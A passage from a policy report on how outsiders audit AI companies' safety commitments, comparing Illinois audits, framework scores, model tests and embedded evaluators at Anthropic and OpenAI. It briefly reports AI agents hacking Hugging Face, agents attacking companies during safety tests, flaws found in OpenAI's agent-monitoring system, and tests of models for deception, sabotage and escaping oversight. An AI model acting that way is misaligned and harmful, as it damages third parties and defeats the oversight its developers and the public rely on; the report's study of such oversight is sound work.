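The rewrite isn't good evidence that audits cause companies to promise less. Illinois hadn't yet passed its law, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason, not the burden of being checked. Anthropic had already committed to outside compliance reviews, and California had just made it a legal duty to follow a published framework. Either could have influenced the decision, but these facts don't show that either did.

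An auditor could also easily miss the change. The new policy added commitments to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, so the total number of commitments might not fall. An auditor who worked only from the new text could find that Anthropic had kept every promise in it. An auditor would notice that the old pledge was gone only if her register still listed it, with its end date.

Lawmakers can respond by setting minimum contents for the framework, so that companies can't delete whatever they would rather not have audited. Illinois does this by requiring the framework to cover ten subjects. One is model theft, so a developer must describe how it secures its unreleased models. But the Act mostly requires a company to describe its "approach" to each subject, without requiring a particular level of protection. A company could cover model theft by promising to keep its model weights on computers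 with no internet connection, or by promising "appropriate security measures".

A stronger minimum would require specific actions. Section 10 already requires a few, such as publishing a report with every new model. A company can't weaken that duty by editing its framework, and the auditor has to check it every year. Lawmakers could add other duties, such as testing every new model for hacking skills before release. But a test written into law may be out of date within a year, while a company can revise its framework in a week. It may therefore be better for the law to require the test and let a technical agency update the method.

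Even with strict minimums, developers have an incentive to drop promises that go beyond them, though publicity may discourage this. Section 10 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, and the auditor has to check that it did. The auditor could also list every commitment withdrawn or weakened since the previous audit. If a developer cut its framework from 45 commitments to 15, the auditor might still find no violations, but the report would list the 30 dropped commitments.

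## What outside reviews of AI developers have covered so far

The audits Illinois requires don't begin until 2028, so until then outsiders have to rely on reviews that researchers started on their own or that AI companies agreed to. Some reviewers read only the published safety frameworks, others test models before release, and a few have worked inside a company's offices. A developer can go through all three kinds of review and still have commitments in its framework that nobody outside the company has checked.

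### Scores for published frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and rated each framework from 0% to 100% on every one. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

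Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best clause any of the twelve had written on each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they concede that low scores may be natural in a young industry. They scored what each company had written and didn't test what it did, so the scores don't measure how many of its promises a company kept.

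Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit. The study has a separate criterion for external audits, but a company can score well on it by promising an audit and then choosing an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which affects all their criteria.

The rankings depend on which documents the scorer reads. Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers safety practices outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Scores also depend on the version of the framework, and Anthropic has since replaced the May 2025 version scored here. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organization behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

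### What the public record can't settle

Anyone can check whether a firm has kept a promise to publish something, without access to its offices. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model and its tests), although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

They also found an example of why a register needs dates. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left them out. Someone who read only the August version would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft thresholds.

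Most safety commitments concern things that happen inside the company. For example, a developer might promise to test its best model for hacking skills every three months and to have a safety committee approve each release. If it publishes nothing about the tests, outsiders can't tell whether it ran them. If it publishes a summary, they still have only the company's own account. Stelling and colleagues note that their method may underrate a company that works carefully but writes little, and overrate one that writes detailed promises and ignores them. They conclude that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without an independent audit.

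Public evidence can prove some breaches, but it can rarely prove that a company kept a promise about its internal work. For example, a leaked email might show that a promised committee never met, but reviewers can't conclude that it did meet just because no such email has leaked.

### Tests of models

Outside evaluators have tested models for longer than they have examined companies. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside teams examined whether GPT-5 could work autonomously for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named the testers it had worked with, including the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The government tests take place under voluntary agreements, according to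 OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

These tests can give strong evidence about a model's abilities, but an early version may differ from the one customers get. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, faced this problem with GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage saying that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own further training of the model, before it could reliably judge the risks. METR also explained there that its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI consisted of informal pilots. It didn't want people to assume it had formally audited those companies.

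In the coverage matrix, a model test usually fills only the model-level entry for a commitment, leaving the entries for the safeguards and the release decision blank.

A government or nonprofit may also test several companies' models for the same danger. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study of whether AI models could start running without permission inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR placed one of its researchers inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, which went well beyond testing a model through its public website. But METR chose its questions to fit one danger, so the study wasn't designed to cover every promise in the four companies' frameworks.

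### Security and management certificates

A developer may also have a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate, or an ISO 42001 certificate for how it manages AI. Here too, the reader should first check which legal entity and systems the document lists. Suppose an AI company's certificate lists its American subsidiary, its chatbot for businesses and the interface programmers use to access its models. The certificate then does not cover the computers on which the company trains its next model, though that model's weights may be what a thief wants most and the framework probably includes a promise to protect them.

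Unlike the other two, ISO 42001 is specifically about AI, but it is a standard for management systems, so the auditor checks whether the company has procedures for setting objectives, assessing risks and correcting mistakes. A company could have all of these and still release a model before finishing the tests it promised in its safety framework. A reader could count the certificate as covering that promise only if the audit report included a test of actual release decisions.

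### METR's reviews of risk reports

Some of METR's work is closer to an audit of a company's own claims. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low enough or explains what danger remains. METR has reviewed several of these reports with more access than ordinary readers get.

For a pilot review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In its review of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) had the unredacted text. It also judged Anthropic's redactions, including how much the company had removed and whether its public reasons were good. This is useful to outsiders, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

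A later review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the one on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. The reviewers drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence.

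METR's review covers only the part of the report named in its title. METR examined whether Anthropic's claims about a risk were well supported, not whether staff had complied with the framework.

By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission outside compliance reviews. METR's reviews of individual risk reports don't fulfil such a promise. To confirm that either firm has kept its promise, a reader would need the reviewer's name, the period examined and a report that addresses the commitments in the firm's framework.

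### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the software company Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own for an extended time.) OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine internal records of the incident, and they reported in August.

OpenAI's outside reviewers spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days and then invited them back twice, for a total of at most 18 person-days. By comparison, PwC spent fifteen weeks at Facebook's headquarters on its first privacy assessment of the company.

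The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones concludes that it was "not exactly a complete study". That is fair if "complete" means that people read everything. Still, the public doesn't usually get an outside account of a serious incident based on the company's own records.

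METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their devices never left the building.

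The two researchers found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the terms barred the researchers from independently disclosing what it had redacted. The review covered the monitoring system only as it existed up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked.

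An incident investigation or a test of one safeguard can find serious problems that a clause-by-clause audit would miss, but neither can show how many of OpenAI's other commitments the company kept.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" resemble bank examiners, some of whom have desks inside the banks they supervise.

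Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a wider purpose for embedded evaluators in general, who can follow the decisions behind a model, talk directly to employees and verify that the company is "keeping its safety commitments". If Anthropic holds to that description, its evaluators could do much of what a compliance reviewer does.

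METR began its embedded work at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

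Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its ongoing review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.

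Access like an employee's is much better than a folder of selected documents, but it doesn't determine what the evaluator checks. An evaluator who can read almost anything may still spend all year on one danger and never check the firm's promise about whistleblowers. METR has said that its report will describe its scope and limitations, so readers should be able to compare the scope with Anthropic's commitments.

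### The dismissals at OpenAI

Before OpenAI announced its own evaluators, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. In October they published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and said their dismissal was frightening their former colleagues.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired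 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and called the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter discussed. It also said that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

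Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published evidence of the breach and the researchers say they never received it. Both sides may also be partly right, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule in good faith while trying to answer an evaluator's question.

Whatever the reason, the dispute matters for later reviews because an employee who isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator will probably say less. She may be the only person who knows that a team skipped a test, and a skipped test leaves no record for the evaluator to find. A company can reduce the problem by giving staff a written rule on what they may share with evaluators and letting them speak in private. METR asked developers for private staff interviews in a proposal it published that same month.

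### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their users or developers. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for understanding how models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The table compares the four organizations' work with that of the evaluators at Anthropic.

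| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of the company's own risk teams |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and records, and approved staff, for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model and records from that run |
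| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which the company hasn't defined |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model gets rewards for good results, and alignment means that a model does what people intend.)

The pilots are narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's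 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees.

Apollo Research follows fairly strict rules on interviews. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it another way. These rules would discourage a worker who wants to report a broken promise quietly.

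OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The terms have some strengths too. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Readers can use such a list to tell exclusions from scope limitations, which is harder with most audit reports.

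The larger gap is in what the assessments cover. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The table supports this claim. Transluce comes closest to such a check, because it will examine OpenAI's tests and hopes to learn in early 2027 how the results affect release decisions. If that follow-up goes ahead, it could cover some of OpenAI's promises about when it may release a model.

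OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That may well be correct, since the accord calls only for an outside check that controls work as intended. Altman's separate promise of employee-like access hasn't yet been kept, judging by the published terms, and it needs its own row in OpenAI's register.

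### Compared with a full audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal of January 2026, sets a standard against which to judge these reviews. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organization, including its computing hardware, its decisions and the models it uses only internally. They list four groups of risks:

- people misusing an AI system on purpose
- the system behaving in ways nobody intended
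- theft of models or user data
- wider social harms, such as addiction to chatbots

OpenAI's four assessors work almost entirely on the second group, while SecureBio's review at Anthropic belongs to the first. Neither company has announced an embedded review focused on theft or social harms, although METR's broad access at Anthropic might let it look at security.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and assesses risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible when they wrote.

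OpenAI's pilots look most like level 1, with unusually good access to a few systems. METR has the access at Anthropic that level 2 requires, but access is only part of the definition. If METR's report covers only one kind of risk, it won't be the company-wide assessment that Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

They also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and withdraw it when those conditions change. This matters because systems can change quickly. OpenAI, for example, was changing its monitoring system before the pilot review of it had finished. Each tick in a register's matrix therefore needs an expiry condition as well as a date, for example "Tested in July, valid until the company replaces the monitor".

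The proposal lets individual audits specialize, as long as together they cover everything. The EU makes each online platform responsible for ensuring that its audits do this, but no company or agency has yet taken on that responsibility for the embedded evaluators.

### Cost, security and capacity

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A smaller developer couldn't spend nearly as much as Anthropic. But much of that money will presumably go into developing new tests, and checking whether a company kept its written promises costs far less. A reviewer checking whether the safety committee met before each release, for example, mostly needs the minutes and an hour with its members.

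Developers also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor or have them stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on the developer's computers in the developer's offices reduces this risk. Other restrictions, such as a ban on all note-taking, are harder to justify.

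There may not be enough qualified people to do these audits. If a framework contains 45 commitments and each takes one person two weeks to check properly, a team of six would need 15 weeks to audit one company. Auditing all twelve companies with published frameworks would take the same team 180 weeks, or about three and a half years. Auditing every company each year would take four such teams, and these people would have no time left to investigate incidents or test models. AI agents could speed up the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators' experience suggests that someone has to check the agents' work.

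### Who pays the evaluator?

Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has also written that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is a large consulting firm and is unlikely to depend on one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has some interest in customers believing that the technology is safe.

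According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and public institutions. In earlier years, companies gave it free computing credits for its research. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides the office. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work look more like consulting than auditing.

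An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company. OpenAI chose its four assessors and approves the individual staff from Transluce, and an organization that writes a critical report could lose access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms, so that a company can't seek out the most accommodating auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an independent body to supervise auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation. If that body also checked each audit's scope against the developer's published commitments, an evaluator who insisted on testing an awkward promise would not be alone in asking for it.

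## Testing the method on two AI safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a main safety framework, a second document for regulators, and newer promises in posts and reports, so an evaluator must find where a promise is written down before testing it. The evaluator can see where the method works and where it doesn't by taking one commitment from each company on each of ten topics and looking for a review that would check it.

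### Which document is the framework?

The Anthropic text is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI text is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model Astra had crossed a threshold, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. Either company could have changed its text since, so an auditor should confirm the version on the day the work starts.

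The dates matter most for Anthropic. The version list on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) and the changelog in the policy show five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. Version 2.2 still applied in January, so an audit covering all of 2026 would have to deal with at least six versions.

Both companies also have a separate document on legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. An auditor who works only from the governance document might miss those practices.

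Anthropic makes a similar division in a footnote. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves legal definitions to "separate compliance frameworks". Under the Illinois law, a risk can count as catastrophic if it involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. An attack that killed sixty people could therefore fall under the law but not under the policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a claim by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use of models. If he is right, whether anyone audits that subject depends on which document the audit uses.

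### Anthropic's commitments

| No. | Topic | Operative words | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Capability testing | Risk Reports "will document" the evaluations of each model in scope | Firm |
| A2 | Internal use of models | "Within 30 days of determining" that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, "we will publish an analysis" | Firm, conditional |
| A3 | Security of model weights | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Firm, but "Specifics may change" |
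| A4 | Testing of safeguards | "Develop our internal red-teaming of our deployment safeguards" until it outperforms outside testers | Goal |
| A5 | Release decisions | A named officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions" | Firm |
| A6 | Conditions for stopping | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" if Anthropic has a clear lead | Firm, conditional |
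| A7 | Incident handling | None | Absent |
| A8 | Staff reporting channels | A process for "anonymous or identified reports" of possible breaches | Firm |
| A9 | Outside review | "we will commission a third-party review" about once a year | Firm |
| A10 | Changes to the framework | "publicly share the updated version prior to or on its effective date" | Firm |

(ASL-3 is a set of protections against misuse and theft that Anthropic defined in earlier versions of the policy. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

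The commitment in row A3 sets a level of protection but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular measures for providing it. In 2024 Anthropic described specific measures, such as requiring several people to authorize access to model weights, but called those descriptions non-binding. An auditor would need a dated list of the protections to check that the company "maintained" them.

Row A5 names the person who decides but sets no fixed standard that a model must meet. In May 2025, under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model past a capability threshold had to have the required safeguards in place before release. An auditor could have compared the release date with the date the safeguards went live. Now she can check whether the officer approved the release, but it is mostly up to an adequacy review to judge whether the reasons in the Risk Report hold up.

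The policy has rules for investigating staff reports of noncompliance, but no commitment on what happens when a model causes harm. This omission matters in practice because AI agents have attacked real companies during safety tests, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* notes. Anthropic may deal with incidents in its compliance framework or elsewhere, so the register should list the commitment as "absent from the policy" and leave open whether the company has made it elsewhere.

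One clause makes the register much longer than ten rows. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to "keep our future practices in line with this description" or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on review before internal deployment, monitoring of internal use and security of model weights. Each practice in those sections therefore becomes a separate commitment, and an auditor who reads only the 21-page policy will miss all of these commitments.

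A promise to publish an analysis within thirty days belongs in the register because it is specific enough to break. An auditor can check it while it is in force, even if the company can withdraw it later. A critic might object to registering any of the policy, since thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the rewritten version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. That is a fair point about the goals, which Anthropic itself describes as "not hard commitments".

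### OpenAI's commitments

Most of OpenAI's newest safety promises are outside its framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company posted on 18 November, describes how it now trains, tests and releases models. The post uses the plain present tense, which counts as a definite commitment.

| No. | Topic | Operative words or rule | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Capability testing | "We evaluate both models and safeguards at each stage" | November post | Firm |
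| O2 | Internal use of models | Monitoring of "all internal deployments that use tools" | November post | Firm |
| O3 | Security of model weights | | | Open |
| O4 | Testing of safeguards | "We continuously red-team this system", meaning the sealed-off research systems | November post | Firm |
| O5 | Release decisions | Extra safeguards for models with High cybersecurity capability | Preparedness Framework | Disputed trigger |
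| O6 | Conditions for stopping | Pausing or holding back models "when we need more time to meet our safety standards" | November post | No fixed trigger |
| O7 | Incident handling | | | Open |
| O8 | Staff reporting channels | | | Open |
| O9 | Outside review | Evaluators will get access like an employee's | Sam Altman, September 2026 | Firm |
| O10 | Changes to the framework | | | Open |

An open row still needs exact wording from the framework, the governance document or the November post. It isn't evidence that OpenAI has promised nothing. For example, METR found an update policy in all twelve frameworks it compared, so row O10 should have an entry. An auditor has to fill these rows before agreeing on a scope.

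One sentence in the post belongs on the separate list of optional wording: decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group", an internal committee.

Rows O1 and O4 sound alike but need different tests. OpenAI could evaluate every safeguard once at each stage without attacking its research systems "continuously". The auditor would need the dates of the attacks and would have to decide how long a gap "continuously" allows. For row O2, OpenAI says it monitors in "most" settings and in all internal deployments that use tools. The auditor should start with a list of internal deployments from the computing records, not the monitoring team's list.

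### The coverage matrix

The matrix has fifteen rows because it omits the absent commitment and the four open rows. "Covered" means the review would have to check the commitment, and "partly" means it would produce some evidence about it. "Not" means it normally wouldn't produce any, and "unclear" means the published terms don't settle the matter. The marks are one reading of the laws, terms and frameworks, and no auditor has confirmed them. A careful reader could defend different marks in several cells.

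| No. | Commitment | Illinois audit | Security certificate | Outside model evaluation | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Publish evaluation results | Covered | Not | Partly | Partly |
| A2 | Analyse riskier internal models | Covered | Not | Not | Unclear |
| A3 | Maintain security protections | Covered | Partly | Not | Unclear |
| A4 | Outperform outside testers | Unclear | Not | Partly | Partly |
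| A5 | Officer approves releases | Covered | Not | Not | Partly |
| A6 | Delay when in the lead | Partly | Not | Partly | Partly |
| A8 | Let staff report breaches | Covered | Not | Not | Unclear |
| A9 | Commission a yearly review | Covered | Not | Not | Unclear |
| A10 | Publish changes on time | Covered | Not | Not | Unclear |
| O1 | Evaluate at each stage | Partly | Not | Partly | Partly |
| O2 | Monitor internal tool use | Partly | Not | Not | Partly |
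| O4 | Red-team research systems | Partly | Partly | Not | Not |
| O5 | Add safeguards at High cyber | Covered | Not | Partly | Unclear |
| O6 | Hold models back | Partly | Not | Not | Not |
| O9 | Give employee-like access | Not | Not | Not | Partly |

The Illinois column assumes that both texts stay the same until 2028 and that the auditor accepts the two main frameworks as the ones the law requires. OpenAI's four promises from the November post are marked only "partly" because the auditor would have to check whether the statements were false, but not whether the company kept doing what it described. Altman's promise of access is marked "not" because breaking a promise doesn't make it a false statement.

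Row A6 was hard to mark. Anthropic must delay only if it has, or will soon have, a model that can fully automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. An auditor can read Anthropic's assessment of its competitors but can't inspect their laboratories. The trigger may also be closer than it was in the summer. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a second-hand account of a Financial Times story, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The auditor needs to know which part before writing "not triggered" in any row.

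Row A2 has a weakness because the thirty days begin when Anthropic "determines" that an internal model is significantly riskier. If the test results arrive in March and the company reaches its conclusion in June, it can publish in July and be on time. The Illinois auditor should therefore record the dates of both the results and the decision.

The two companies' entries in the last column differ because their terms differ. METR's subject at Anthropic is broad, covering risks, incidents and practices. METR could ask for the log of staff reports, but nothing published requires it to, so row A8 is marked "unclear". OpenAI's pilots have narrower subjects, and a promise outside them is marked "not". Row O5 is an exception because Transluce hopes to study how test results affect release decisions. According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic also plans to sort its evaluators into three tiers by access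 and freedom to publish, so an "unclear" might become "covered" for one evaluator and "not" for another.

The totals are:

| Review | Covered | Partly | Not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Security certificate | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Outside model evaluation | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Embedded evaluator | 0 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| All 60 cells | 8 | 19 | 26 | 7 |

All eight "covered" marks are in the column for the Illinois audit, which doesn't begin until 2028. None of the other three reviews would have to check any of the fifteen commitments in full. If the Illinois auditor used the companies' legal documents instead of the main frameworks, only the commitments repeated in those documents would still be covered.

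Anthropic has promised a yearly review (row A9) that could fill some of the gap sooner. It is to assess whether the company "adhered to this policy's main procedural commitments". Six of the nine Anthropic rows are procedural (A1, A2, A5, A8, A9 and A10), and a thorough reviewer could cover all six, more than the other three current reviews cover together. But the policy doesn't define "main", and if Anthropic decides which commitments qualify, it can set the scope before the review begins. The clause also contains no promise to publish the result.

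### An ambiguous trigger: GPT-5.3-Codex

The commitment in row O5 has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity. It was doing so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and, by doing so, California's law. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have these safeguards in place before release.

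OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong, but it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report, where it had tried to clarify its meaning. OpenAI said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether one condition is enough or the framework requires two. For a model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity, the possible results are:

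| Were the safeguards in place at release? | Did the model have long-range autonomy? | If High cyber capability is enough | If both conditions are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Kept | Kept, or not triggered |
| No | Yes | Broken | Broken |
| No | No | Broken | Not triggered |

The choice of reading changes the result only in the last row, so an auditor can avoid much of the argument by first checking system records from before the release date to see whether the safeguards were in place. If they were, OpenAI kept its commitment on either reading. If they weren't, she looks at the evidence on autonomy. If the model could work alone for long periods, OpenAI would be in breach on its own reading.

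OpenAI's evidence on autonomy also needs a date. A test from January would show that the company had considered the condition before it released the model. An assessment written after the complaint would be much weaker support, even if its conclusion was correct.

If the case falls in the last row, the auditor has to interpret the clause. The register should keep the framework's original sentence and list OpenAI's clarification separately, with its own date. The clarification is evidence of what the company intended, but OpenAI published it with the model, so earlier readers couldn't have known about it. It also favours the company that wrote it. Contract lawyers often read an unclear clause against whoever drafted it, for much the same reason.

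*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, noted that cyber was the only category that triggered certain safeguards. This fits the Midas Project's reading slightly better, but a passing remark doesn't settle the question. The fairest report would give the result under both readings and tell OpenAI to fix the sentence. The dispute as reported doesn't establish that OpenAI broke California's law.

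The same problem could come up at the next threshold, Critical. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* says that tougher safeguards apply to models that can find and use new security flaws "as well as" plan and carry out novel attacks. It is unclear from this whether a model needs both abilities to trigger them. When OpenAI explained why Astra was Critical, it mentioned only the first, which suggests one is enough. The auditor should settle this from the framework itself before relying on a summary.

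Anthropic has had trouble with unclear wording too. When it reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. It said the policy's definition of the interval was ambiguous, then clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but a reader who had only the new version would see a six-month interval and couldn't tell that the company had missed the earlier deadline.

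### A promise that changed in July

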